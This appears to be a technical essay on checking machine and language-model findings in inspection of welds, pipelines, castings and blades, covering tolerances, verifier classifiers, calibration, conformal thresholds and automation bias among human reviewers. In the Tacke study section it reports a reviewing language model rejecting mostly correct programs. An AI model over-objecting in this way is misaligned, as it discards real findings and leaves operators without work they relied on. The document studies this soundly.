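Pipeline operators can often measure a flaw without cutting the pipe. They send an inspection tool through the line, dig up some of the places where it reported flaws, and measure those flaws from outside. The American Petroleum Institute's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021), the third edition of its standard API 1163, covers how to qualify such tools. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-line inspection of pipelines* requires US gas pipeline operators to comply with API 1163 in mandatory in-line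 inspections, although the online code (eCFR) lists the second edition, from 2013.

A tool's supplier states how accurate its measurements are. For metal loss, a common specification is that the error in reported depth is at most 10% of the wall thickness in 80% of measurements. Irth's *API 1163 3rd Edition* describes three levels of validation. The first uses existing evidence, such as records, past excavations or earlier inspections. In the second, the operator compares the share of measurements within tolerance with the stated 80%. The third estimates the tool's actual bias and tolerance.

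The industry guidance that Irth describes requires at least six measurements for the second level and ten for the third. If all six measurements are within tolerance, they show at 95% confidence only that the tool meets its tolerance at least 61% of the time. Demonstrating 80% would take 14 measurements, all within tolerance. Irth reports that only one of 21 suppliers met the common specification, but it sells software for these validations and so has an interest in the result.

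The field measurement has its own error, which API 1163 allows the operator to include:

combined tolerance = √(tool tolerance² + field tolerance²)

A less certain field measurement makes it easier for a tool to appear to meet its specification, as the inspection company ROSEN points out. Suppose a tool with a tolerance of 1.0 mm reports a depth of 4.0 mm, and a technician measures 2.8 mm. If the technician's tolerance is 0.1 mm, the combined tolerance is about 1.0 mm, and the tool's measurement fails because the difference of 1.2 mm is too large. If the technician's tolerance is 1.0 mm, the combined tolerance is 1.4 mm, and the tool's measurement passes.

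Physical measurement is less reliable for checking cracks than corrosion. Tom Oldfield, a ROSEN manager writing in *World Pipelines* in 2023, explains that technicians can measure corrosion pits with gauges or laser scanners that are far more accurate than the in-line inspection tool. Field measurements of cracks sometimes have larger errors than the tool's, and two technicians can get very different results with the same equipment and procedure. He recommends testing technicians on samples with known flaws before relying on their measurements.

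An operator could validate a language model's depth claims in the same way, by setting a tolerance in advance and comparing the claims with measurements of the part. The tolerance for the technician's measurement would have to come from tests on known flaws, because a guess that was too wide would make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Finding what the model missed

Excavations at reported flaws can confirm every claim a model made and still leave the cracks it missed in the pipe.

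The choice of excavation sites can also distort the estimate of sizing error. According to ROSEN's *Improving confidence in ILI data through in-field verification*, operators usually dig up the most critical reported features first. This is sensible for safety, but if some flaws look critical partly because the model overestimated their depth, the excavated sites will have a larger share of overestimates than the full set of findings.

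Digging at random is an inefficient way to find missed flaws. If one pipe section in 1,000 contains an unreported crack, 100 random excavations have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Oldfield describes a better option, where the operator builds a length of pipe with known flaws into the line. The tool then inspects those flaws under working conditions, so the operator can count the flaws it misses and check the sizes it reports. Artificial flaws may still be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

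An algorithm can also search the whole recording for flaws the model didn't list, but that search needs a separate test for false calls. FactCheXcker normally edits a report only if the report mentions a breathing tube. When Heiman and colleagues ran it on every image, it found tubes that the reports had missed, but precision fell significantly. When tested separately, the tube-detection component was right in about 57% of the images where it reported a tube.

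## Can a trained classifier or a second language model check a finding?

A complete rule for telling a crack's echo from a weld root's is hard to write, so classical algorithms have to refer many such findings. A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples. A second language model can take the image, the finding and the procedure together as input and flag any claim as doubtful. Either can act as the verifier, but their error rates hold only for data similar to the data used to train and test them.

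### A language model that reviews a detector

Liu and colleagues compared three arrangements on the 143 X-ray test images of aluminium castings: the language model drawing boxes around flaws by itself, the trained detector working alone, and the language model reviewing the detector's boxes. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. A flaw counted as small if its box covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows averages over three runs.

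| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Precision, small flaws | Recall, small flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.18% | 7.86% | 0.08% | 1.47% |
| Detector alone | 92.68% | 98.94% | 90.95% | 98.51% |
| Detector, then language model | 94.77% | 98.38% | 91.49% | 97.08% |

A language model that is bad at finding flaws can still be worth testing as a verifier. For every 100 flaws, the language model alone found about eight and drew several hundred false boxes. It was much more useful as a reviewer, because the detector had already done the searching. The model received the original X-ray and a copy with the detector's boxes drawn on it, and judged whether each marked area looked like a flaw.

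The benefit of the review depended on the size of the flaw. Per 100 small flaws, the detector found 98.5, and its precision of 0.9095 implies about 9.8 false calls. After the review, 97.1 true findings and 9.0 false calls remained, so the review discarded more true findings (about 1.4) than false calls (about 0.8). For large flaws, it lost no true findings and cut false calls from 5.6 to 2.2 per 100 flaws.

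The language model rejected 60% of the false calls among large boxes but only 8% among small ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it rejects real flaws when they have low contrast or lie behind overlapping structures. Three runs are too few to measure the loss of recall precisely, since recall on small flaws varied by up to about a percentage point between runs.

Some of the removed boxes may have been duplicates rather than false calls on sound metal. In two of the three published examples, the language model rejected a second box around a flaw that the detector had already marked. Removing duplicates makes the report tidier, but it doesn't save anyone from cutting into sound metal, and a fixed rule about overlapping boxes could remove many of the same duplicates. In the third example, the detector gave a faint flaw a score of 0.472. A cut-off at 0.5 would have dropped it, but the language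 model marked it as uncertain and referred it to an expert.

A fairer test would compare the review with the same detector at a stricter confidence threshold. Raising the threshold also removes false calls and some true findings, but it takes no extra time. Liu and colleagues compare the review with their detector at a single setting and with five other detectors. One of these, YOLOX-s, reached 94.61% precision and 96.93% recall without a language model. The review kept more true findings than YOLOX-s at about the same precision, partly because it started with a better detector.

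An operator would also find the review hard to adjust, because its thresholds are verbal ratings and there is no number to lower if it rejects too many small flaws. The review takes 45 to 60 seconds for an image with three to five boxes, while the detector takes less than a second. At 50 seconds each, 10,000 images would occupy one processor for almost six days.

The test images came from the same series of castings as the training images, so the results probably overstate how well both components perform. The language model also learned its report format from about 100 of the training images. A casting with an unfamiliar shape could mislead the detector and its reviewer in the same way.

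### A detector that constrains the report

Conversely, a detector can limit what the language model writes. Software can *anchor* the report by putting the detector's results into the language model's prompt. It can also *veto* parts of the report by removing any claim without a matching detection.

Malikussaid and Gohar built an anchored system for wind turbine blades. The detector draws a box around each defect, and a fixed program assigns the box's centre to a cell in a three-by-three grid. If the centre is 75% of the way across the image and 13.5% of the way down, the program calculates column ⌊3 × 0.75⌋ = 2 and row ⌊3 × 0.135⌋ = 0, counting from zero. This is the top right cell, which the program labels "Trailing Edge". The label and the box's corners go into the prompt, and the language model writes the report from them.

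The calculation is exact, but the label depends on the trailing edge being on the right of the photograph. If the drone photographs the blade from the other side, the trailing edge may be on the left, and the report would then name the wrong edge even though it matches the detector's output. Software would need the camera's position to catch this error.

Anchoring made the reports more faithful to the detector. In tests that added one component at a time, adding coordinates to the prompt lowered the rate of invented content from 49% to 29%. Training the language model on example reports lowered it to 18%, and adding the text of the repair procedure lowered it to 4%. A separate language model scored the reports.

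None of these steps makes the detector more accurate. Its precision on the test images was 78.7%, so about one in five of its boxes did not match a marked defect. If a box surrounds undamaged coating, the system still retrieves the procedure for coating damage and recommends a repair. An auditor could trace every word of that recommendation to its source even though the blade does not need the repair.

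A veto would address the opposite problem, in which the language model reports a defect that the detector has not found. The software would have to match the words in the report to the detector's categories, such as by treating "chipped paint" as coating damage. The veto would also delete true findings whenever the detector missed the defect. With the blade detector, it would delete about 15% of the true findings in the small-defect classes, if the detector's misses were independent of the language model's. Referring unmatched claims to a person would avoid this loss.

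A classifier that fact-checks machine-written radiology reports is a more flexible veto, because it does not need a separate list of detections. It takes an image and one sentence, such as "There is fluid at the base of the left lung", and returns a score for whether the sentence is true of that image. Developers can create training examples from reliable reports by leaving some sentences unchanged and altering others, for instance by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting "no".

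The same method could produce training examples for weld reports by changing "crack" to "pore" or moving a flaw from 210 mm to 310 mm. But the classifier learns to catch the errors its developers inserted. When a language model mistakes a weld root for a crack, the error is subtler than a swapped word because the false sentence fits the image quite well. Developers should therefore test the classifier on real errors from the proposer it will check.

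### A classifier on an unfamiliar specimen

Two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest (PNNL) and Oak Ridge (ORNL), have studied how classifiers perform when the specimen changes. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on ultrasonic images of a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested on a pipe section with three fatigue cracks. The network flagged none of the 128 images that showed a crack.

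The network also raised no false calls on the 352 images without cracks, so its accuracy was 73%. The other 128 images were slices through the same three cracks, the deepest of which extended through 66% of the wall. As a verifier, the network would have rejected every true finding from this pipe section, and its lack of false calls could have made it seem reliable.

A network trained on the same plate recognised 262 of 270 flawed images from a different pipe and raised no false calls on 327 sound ones. Testing on a single new specimen can therefore make a network look better or worse than it is.

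In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) earlier used the same plate and pipe section and varied the conditions more systematically. They trained a network on images of the plate from a 45-degree shear-wave probe, then tested it on other data.

| Test data | Flawed images found | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second plate with similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
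| Second plate, without correction for signal gain | 28% | 0% |
| Second plate, with uncropped images | 0% | 0% |
| Second plate, with a longitudinal-wave probe | 0% | 0% |
| Original plate, with a 60-degree beam | 0% | 0% |
| Pipe section with three cracks | 31% | 8% |
| Two specimens with welds between different metals | 7% and 2% | 2% and 0% |

The results for the second plate are the most instructive because the metal and the saw cuts stayed the same. Leaving out a software step that trims noise from the images alone reduced detection from 83% to zero. An operator who updates the image-processing software could therefore disable a verifier without changing the model.

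On the pipe section, the network flagged some images of each of the three cracks, so an analyst who examined the flagged images might have found them all. The share of flawed images found is therefore not the same as the probability of detecting a crack. Sun and colleagues suggest that the network did poorly because the cracks were small and lay on the far side of the weld from the probe. The path through the weld is a more likely cause than crack size, because the network recognised 16% of the images of the deepest crack and 54% of those of the shallowest.

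More training data only partly helped. When Sun and colleagues added the second plate to the training set, the network found 95% of the flawed images from the pipe section but also flagged half of the sound ones. The extra images showed more saw cuts of similar size, so they added little variety. In another test, a network trained with a 60-degree beam and tested at 45 degrees found 99% of the flawed images but also flagged 84% of the sound ones.

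A change in conditions can therefore make a verifier reject everything or accept nearly everything. A verifier that accepts nearly everything retains almost all true findings, but this high retention rate is misleading because the verifier also lets through many false calls. For each combination of part, probe and processing, an operator needs both the share of true findings retained and the share of false calls accepted.

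Retraining on suitable examples can recover some of the lost accuracy. A network trained only on the three cracks in the pipe section wrongly flagged 67% of the flaw-free images from one plate and 99% from the other. After further training on four saw cuts from another pipe, those rates fell to 9% and 22%, and the network detected 89% and 83% of the flawed images. Sun and colleagues point out that a qualified network would probably need requalification after such a change.

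These experiments used few specimens and small research networks rather than the commercial weld-analysis tool that PNNL has also tested, so the results may overstate how badly a network trained on more varied data would perform. They still show that a classifier returns an answer for any image, including one taken under conditions absent from its training data. The researchers could check those answers against known crack locations, which a plant operator does not have.

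### A second language model as reviewer

A reviewing language model does not have to be trained on a particular probe. Its weakness is that some models object more readily than others. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, using a task where a computer could establish the right answer. Their results come from materials modelling, so they can show how a reviewer might behave but not how often it would be right about an inspection image.

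One language model, the Creator, wrote programs that predict the stress in a material from its deformation. A second instance of the same model, the Inspector, read the code and checked it against nine physical constraints, such as the requirement that an undeformed material store no energy. When the Inspector reported a violation, the Creator revised the program and resubmitted it. Separate numerical tests then checked whether the approved programs met the constraints.

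The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, each in three arrangements. The table gives the share of approved programs that passed all the numerical tests.

| Model in both roles | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector that could run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Each percentage is based on about 120 programs (ten runs on each of four data sets, with three programs per run). For Opus, the rise from 90% to 95% amounts to six programs, and chance could explain it. The improvement for Kimi with the tests is much too large to be due to chance.

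The models differed more in their objections. Without the tests, 97% of the programs that the Opus Inspector rejected met every constraint. The Kimi Inspector was right in 63% of its objections, but it let many bad programs through. Across the runs with an Inspector, Opus objected to 15% of first drafts and Kimi to 22%, although Kimi's programs were far more likely to be wrong.

In program design, an unnecessary objection leads to one more revision, so Tacke and colleagues regard Opus's caution as desirable. In inspection, the same behaviour could discard real flaws. If a reviewer rejected 15 findings from a list of 90 true and 10 false ones, and 97% of those rejections were wrong, it would keep only about 75 of the 90 real flaws. If that 84% retention applied at every flaw size, the combined system would never reach 90% detection and so would have no a90. An objection from a language model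 should lead to a referral or a new measurement unless someone has shown that the model's rejections are reliable.

The two models also used the numerical tests differently. The researchers prompted the Inspector to run them only when it was unsure. Opus usually ran one or two, and sometimes skipped a test because it was confident that the program met a constraint it actually violated. Kimi ran either all of them or none. If the Inspector had run every test on every program, all the approved programs would have been correct by definition, since the researchers used the same tests to score the results. Software should therefore run a measurement every time if it takes little compute, instead of leaving the choice to the language model.

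Inspection lacks an equally complete test, so the figure of 83% for Kimi is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

Revision also works differently in inspection, because a Creator can repair a faulty program but a language model cannot make a false finding true by rewording it. If the proposer can rewrite a finding until the reviewer agrees, the final version may only be the most persuasive one. The reviewer should judge the first version, and the software should keep a record of any later ones.

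Tacke and colleagues used the same model for both roles in every run, so their experiment can't show whether an Opus Inspector would have caught more of Kimi's errors, or how far the models' correlated errors limited the gain. An operator would have to count a candidate reviewer's objections to the intended proposer's true and false findings separately, because a reviewer that objects to 15% of each adds no information.

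### What a classifier's score means

A classifier usually gives each finding a score between 0 and 1. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often findings with those scores are correct. To test this, developers take findings already known to be correct or incorrect, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share of its findings that are correct.

Suppose 100 findings have a score of 0.9, and 72 of them are real. Another 100 have a score of 0.6, and 55 are real. The classifier is overconfident by 18 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. A common correction divides the log odds of each score by a constant T:

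corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(score / (1 − score)) / T))

With T = 2.33, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.54, close to the observed shares. The developers would then check the correction on findings they had not used to choose T.

This correction leaves the order of the findings unchanged, so it does not help the classifier separate real flaws from false calls. Even a calibrated score can be useless. In the earlier weld example, 19 of the proposer's 518 findings (3.7%) were real. A classifier that gave every finding a score of 0.037 would be calibrated, but it would provide no reason to confirm one finding over another.

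Calibration also depends on how common real flaws are in the data. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on findings of which half are real, then use it on the weld findings. In the calibration data, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that a finding was real. If the distributions of scores for real flaws and for false calls stay the same, the odds fall to 9 × 19 / 499, or about 0.34, which gives the finding only a 26% chance of being real. Scores calibrated on a benchmark set rich in flaws would be much too high in service.

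Liu and colleagues' system has a step called confidence recalibration, but the step does not compare scores with outcomes in this way. Its formula can never raise a detector's score, so it cannot correct a score that is too low.

### Deciding only the clearer cases

*Selective prediction* lets a verifier abstain when its score is not decisive. Developers set two score thresholds. The verifier confirms findings that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and refers the rest to a person. Developers then report the *coverage*, which is the share of findings the verifier decides, and the error rate on those findings.

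Suppose a classifier wrongly judges 80 of 1,000 findings with known answers. If software refers the 200 findings with the least certain judgments for review, and these include 56 of the errors, 24 errors remain among the other 800. Coverage, the share of findings left to the classifier, is then 80%, and the error rate falls from 8% on all findings to 3% on those 800.

An inspection needs a separate error rate for real flaws. If only 40 of the 1,000 findings are real and 20 of the 24 errors are rejected cracks, the verifier discards half of the cracks despite an error rate of 3%. Developers should set the lower threshold using real flaws alone, because false calls would otherwise dominate the average.

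Abstaining works only if the classifier's errors tend to have intermediate scores. If the classifier gives a tight crack a score of 0.01 because the crack resembles the weld roots in its training data, it won't refer the crack at any reasonable threshold. Sun and colleagues did not measure the uncertainty of their network's answers, so their results don't show whether abstaining would have caught the cracks in the pipe section. They recommend developing confidence estimates for this purpose.

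### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing a threshold so that the average error stays below a stated limit. It requires calibration cases with known answers that developers did not use for training. It treats the classifier as fixed and makes no assumption about how the classifier works.

The developers first define a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. The loss must never increase as the threshold t becomes more lenient. With n calibration cases and a limit of α, they choose the strictest threshold for which

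(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(t) is the loss in case i. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result in the next case. The expected loss in the next case is at most α if that case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of all the cases is equally likely.

For a verifier, each calibration case can be a real flaw that the proposer reported. The loss is 1 if the verifier rejects the flaw and 0 otherwise. Suppose an operator has 199 calibration flaws and wants the verifier to reject no more than 2% of real findings. The sum of the losses plus 1 must be at most 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the operator can choose a threshold at which the verifier rejects up to three of the 199 flaws.

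The operator sorts the 199 scores from lowest to highest. If the lowest four are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11, the verifier can reject findings with scores below 0.11. It would reject a new real flaw only if that flaw's score were among the lowest four of the 200. If the flaws are exchangeable, the new flaw is equally likely to take any position in the order, so the chance is at most 4 / 200, or 2%.

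The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and is weaker than the 95% confidence that inspection engineers normally require. With this procedure and 199 flaws, there is a 44% chance that the true rejection rate is above 2%. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.03, the lowest score among the calibration flaws, so that the verifier rejected none of them.

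The difference matters most when there are few calibration flaws. With 49, the method can set a 2% limit, but the chance of exceeding it is 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 149 flaws, none of them rejected, the same number as in the earlier test of 98% retention.

The guarantee covers only the error that the loss measures. It does not limit false calls, so a poor classifier can satisfy it by rejecting almost nothing. It is also an average over flaws of all sizes, so an operator who needs a limit for small flaws has to calibrate on them separately.

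Several flaws from the same weld may also have similar scores, in which case they are not separate evidence. The operator can then treat each weld as one case and define its loss as the share of its reported flaws that the verifier rejects. With 99 welds and a limit of 5%, the losses may total at most 4. The guarantee applies to the average weld instead of the average flaw.

### When the part, probe or site changes

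Exchangeability fails when the new findings differ systematically from the calibration cases. A new probe can change every signal, a thicker wall can weaken the echoes, and another site may have kinds of cracks that the calibration set lacks. A new version of the proposer can also break the guarantee, even on the same welds, if it reports fainter flaws than the old one did.

In the ORNL tests, a threshold calibrated on the plate would have had no guarantee on the pipe section. At its usual threshold, the network rejected most of the flawed images from the pipe section, and all of them when the probe changed. A more lenient threshold might have kept some, but nobody could have told from the plate data how lenient it had to be.

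The operator cannot tell from the calculation when this happens. If a different probe lowers the scores of real flaws so that 20% of them fall below 0.11, the verifier rejects ten times as many real flaws as the limit allows, and the only change in the reports is that they contain fewer findings.

Checking a sample of rejected findings is a weak safeguard because most of them are false calls. If the verifier rejects four real flaws and 449 false calls, a random sample of 50 has only about a 37% chance of including at least one of the real flaws. Seeded flaws are a faster way to check how often the verifier rejects real ones. If it rejects four of the first 20 seeded flaws that the proposer finds, a 2% rejection rate for flaws is very hard to believe.

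Statisticians can sometimes adjust for a change in the mix of cases. If a site has a larger share of thick-walled pipes than the calibration set, they can give more weight to the calibration flaws from such pipes. This works when they know how the mix has changed and the calibration set contains enough flaws of each kind. Weighting cannot make up for a lack of data from a probe that the calibration set does not include.

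The operator could instead calibrate each combination of probe and weld type separately, but each one adds to the number of flaws needed. Three probes and two weld types make six combinations. Demonstrating 98% retention at 95% confidence would take 149 true findings without a rejection for each combination, or 894 in total. Pooling the combinations would require fewer findings but could hide poor results from one probe.

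An operator can keep a list of the combinations of part, probe, beam angle and software version that the calibration covers. Software can then compare each scan's settings with the list and refer all findings from any unlisted combination to a person. This would have caught the changes of probe, angle and processing in the ORNL tests. It would not catch a worn probe or an unfamiliar kind of crack, since neither appears in the scan's settings.

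## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

When software refers a finding to a person, the reliability of the inspection depends on how well that person judges the model's findings and how well they search the rest of the data for flaws the model missed. A reviewer can be good at one task and poor at the other, so an operator needs a separate error rate for each.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects both tasks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual division of the resulting errors. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by confirming a false call, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a crack.

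### Inspectors checking an automated aid

The most direct evidence comes from Marija Bertović, a psychologist who studies human error in inspection at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), she analysed how 68 inspection trainees checked seven eddy current images of welds for spent nuclear fuel canisters. The images contained 36 real indications. Each trainee received a list of indications with positions and sizes, supposedly from an automated aid. Bertović had prepared the lists herself and planted seven errors in them.

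| Error in the aid's list | Number planted | Average number accepted | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing indication | 3 | 1.75 | 42% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 52% |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 | 47% |

Every trainee accepted at least one error. They kept about 99% of the real indications that the aid had listed correctly. If the same rates applied to the earlier example of 20 flaws in 10,000 weld regions, reviewers would end up with about 19.2 of the flaws, slightly more than the proposer found alone. They would also keep about 265 of the proposer's 499 false calls. These estimates are rough because each trainee saw only two planted false calls.

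Bertović told half the trainees that the aid was "almost always correct" and the others that it was "not always correct". The two groups rated its performance about equally, probably because the first planted error came within the first ten indications and all of them could see how good the aid was. A warning may not help much anyway. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

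Screen recordings of 44 trainees show how they missed the errors. The procedure required them to measure every indication, but only 39% did. Those who accepted two or three of the missing indications had zoomed in less often than the others. Trainees who caught the aid's first error early accepted fewer errors in total (2.9 compared with 4.1). Seeing the aid fail early may have made them more careful, but careful trainees would also have caught the error sooner.

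The trainees also introduced new errors while checking. About 71% of them changed at least one correct size, and the share of correct sizes fell from 94% in the aid's list to 86% in theirs. Bertović suspects that they misunderstood the sizing rule or entered numbers in the wrong spreadsheet. If a reviewer made the same kind of change when inspecting a real weld, a crack that exceeds the depth limit could be recorded as acceptable.

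The experiment had no group working without the aid, so it doesn't show how many indications the trainees would have missed on their own. Bertović cites a 1999 flight simulation in which participants with an automated aid detected 59% of the problems and those without one detected 97%.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiologists, like inspectors, search noisy images for faults that most images do not contain, and researchers have often tested them with deliberate mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail the best-known experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other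 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw each suggestion while they were deciding, so they may never have formed an opinion of their own.

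Effects are smaller in other study designs. In the 2025 radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's decision and a heat map. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). At these rates, feedback raises the whole group's average accuracy unless it is wrong in more than about 74% of cases. In the weld example, 96% of the proposer's findings were false, so feedback that raises average accuracy on a balanced set of images could lower it for reviewers who see only a model's findings.

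A reviewer can also get the diagnosis right but accept a wrong recommendation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave trainee radiologists wrong risk estimates written by a language model. In 19.4% of cases where they identified the correct BI-RADS grade, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The equivalent in inspection would be an analyst who correctly identifies a pore as harmless and then approves the repair the model recommended. Asking reviewers to judge each claim in a finding separately would at least make this kind of error visible.

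The medical results show that a machine's suggestion can change the answer trained people reach from the same image. Bertović's trainees made the same two kinds of error with inspection data. However, the medical percentages do not apply to inspection, because a mammogram grade has no direct counterpart in a weld report and Dratsch and colleagues made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

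### Why unflagged flaws are hard to notice

People can miss an obvious object when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. An inspector judging the boxes a model has drawn may overlook a crack outside them for the same reason.

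Marks on an image can make this worse. Bertović describes a 2004 study in which experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. A detection program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers who saw the program's marks found fewer of the 20 cancers it had not marked correctly than readers who worked without it.

Rarity adds another difficulty. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can occur even if the reviewer's eyesight and attention stay the same. Suppose each image gives the reviewer an impression of how flaw-like it is, on a scale where sound images average 0 and flawed ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer reports a flaw when the impression is above a threshold c. If a share p of the images contain a flaw, the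 threshold that gives the fewest errors in total is

c = 1.5 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 3

When half of the images contain a flaw, the reviewer's threshold c is 1.5 and the reviewer misses about 7% of flaws. When only one image in 100 contains a flaw, c rises to 3.03 and the reviewer misses about 51%. At that lower rate, the higher threshold produces fewer total errors than a threshold of 1.5 because it avoids many false calls on sound images. A reviewer who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false call would keep the threshold at 1.5.

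The model shows why rarity can matter, but it does not predict a miss rate, because real reviewers don't calculate a threshold. Neither Bertović's experiment nor the mammogram study could measure the effect of rarity, because targets were common in both. Bertović's seven images contained 36 indications, and half of the images in the mammogram study contained cancers.

A language model that proposes findings raises the prevalence of flaws among the findings reviewers judge and lowers it among the unflagged regions they search. In the weld example, flaws make up 0.2% of all regions but 3.7% of the model's findings, which makes the findings easier to judge. Only one of the 9,482 unflagged regions contains a flaw, so a reviewer could search them for days without seeing one and would soon learn to expect nothing.

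Fatigue probably makes both tasks harder, but the available figures do not separate its effect from other causes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. It attributes error rates of up to 15–20% to a combination of work stress, differences in expertise and fatigue. To measure the effect of fatigue alone, an operator would need to have the same reviewers examine comparable images early and late in a shift, and vary the order of the images.

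### A language model in an Erie Canal culvert

Few studies have asked inspectors to judge a language model's findings on a real structure. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) sent a four-legged robot through a drainage pipe 66 m long and 1.2 m wide under the canal in New York State. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, examined a wide image every few metres and proposed regions that might be damaged, with a reason for each. A second camera then took close-ups, and GPT-5 checked its proposals against them.

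Eight people from outside the research team and two specialists from the New York Canal Corporation rated the results. The non-specialists read an official inspection report beforehand.

| Measure | Non-specialists | Canal specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed regions whose reason they accepted (8 scenes) | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| Scenes in which they believed the model had missed no significant defect (8 scenes) | 60.4% | 93.8% |
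| Average rating of the final descriptions, from 1 to 3 (5 scenes) | 2.58 | 2.40 |

The specialists were harder to convince than the non-specialists about what the model showed, and much more confident that it had missed nothing important. Turkar and colleagues suggest that non-specialists could screen findings before specialists see them. That might save time, but the non-specialists in this test accepted more of the model's reasons than the specialists did, so they would probably pass on many findings that a specialist would reject.

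The study's 93.8% "coverage confidence" means that in 15 of 16 judgements (two specialists, eight scenes), a specialist believed the model had missed no significant defect. It is not a detection rate, because nobody compared the model's findings with an independent survey of the pipe, so the number of defects the model missed is unknown. In one scene, both specialists rejected every reason the model gave but still believed it had missed nothing significant. The scene may have contained no significant damage, or the specialists may have overlooked the same damage as the model.

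The abstract also reports that the final assessments "reached 80%". This appears to be the specialists' average rating of 2.4 divided by the maximum of 3. If so, the figure measures the quality of the descriptions, and even the lowest possible rating would give 33%. Turkar and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and subjective scoring, and plan larger tests with objective ground truth.

### Sandia's review screen

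Sandia National Laboratories in the United States is introducing a review process for ceramic parts of nuclear weapons that uses a trained anomaly detector, not a language model. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes how the detector compares small patches of each optical or acoustic image with patterns it has learned and highlights any that look unusual. The operator sees the raw image beside the highlighted one and can confirm the result, override it or add a label such as "crack". If the operator can't decide, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review.

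Showing the raw image makes it easier to judge a highlighted area on its own merits. Sandia also sorts the images by anomaly score, so an operator can often reject a bad part after looking at the first image. But a flaw with a low score appears near the end of the list, after a run of images that look sound, where a reviewer is most likely to miss it.

Sandia's goal is for the system to find more than 99% of defects, but Buntz reports no measured result. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would require a test of at least 299 defects with no misses. The project's leader, Jesse Adamczyk, says manual visual inspection in industry is roughly 80% effective because inspectors get tired and make mistakes, but this is an engineer's estimate, not a measurement at Sandia.

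Operators need about a week of training on the new system, compared with one to two years for the microscope work it replaces. A week may be enough to learn to judge highlighted areas, but it may not be enough to learn to recognise a rare flaw that the detector has not highlighted. Sandia could test this by hiding some of the highlights. The team already damages parts on purpose to get examples of rare defects.

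### When a second reader knows of the first

Inspection companies often rely on human redundancy, in which a second person repeats or checks the work of the first. The benefit depends on how much of the work the second person actually repeats. In the earlier example of two independent searches, a full second search raised POD from 0.95 to 0.995. If the second reader searches a quarter of the data and trusts the first report for the rest, POD rises only to about 0.961.

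People may search less thoroughly because they assume a competent colleague has found everything, feel less responsible for a shared result, or want to avoid contradicting someone they know. Psychologists call this drop in effort *social loafing*. Bertović describes a 1997 experiment in which people checked transcripts containing 12 errors. They made more mistakes when they thought they were working with a reliable partner or computer than when they worked alone.

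Bertović looked for the same effect in inspection and did not find it. In one experiment, 29 people evaluated 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task afterwards. Their results were about the same both times. In another experiment, 55 people checked a partner's report that contained 13 planted errors. Telling some of them that the partner had years of experience made no difference, and on average the checkers found flaws the partner had missed.

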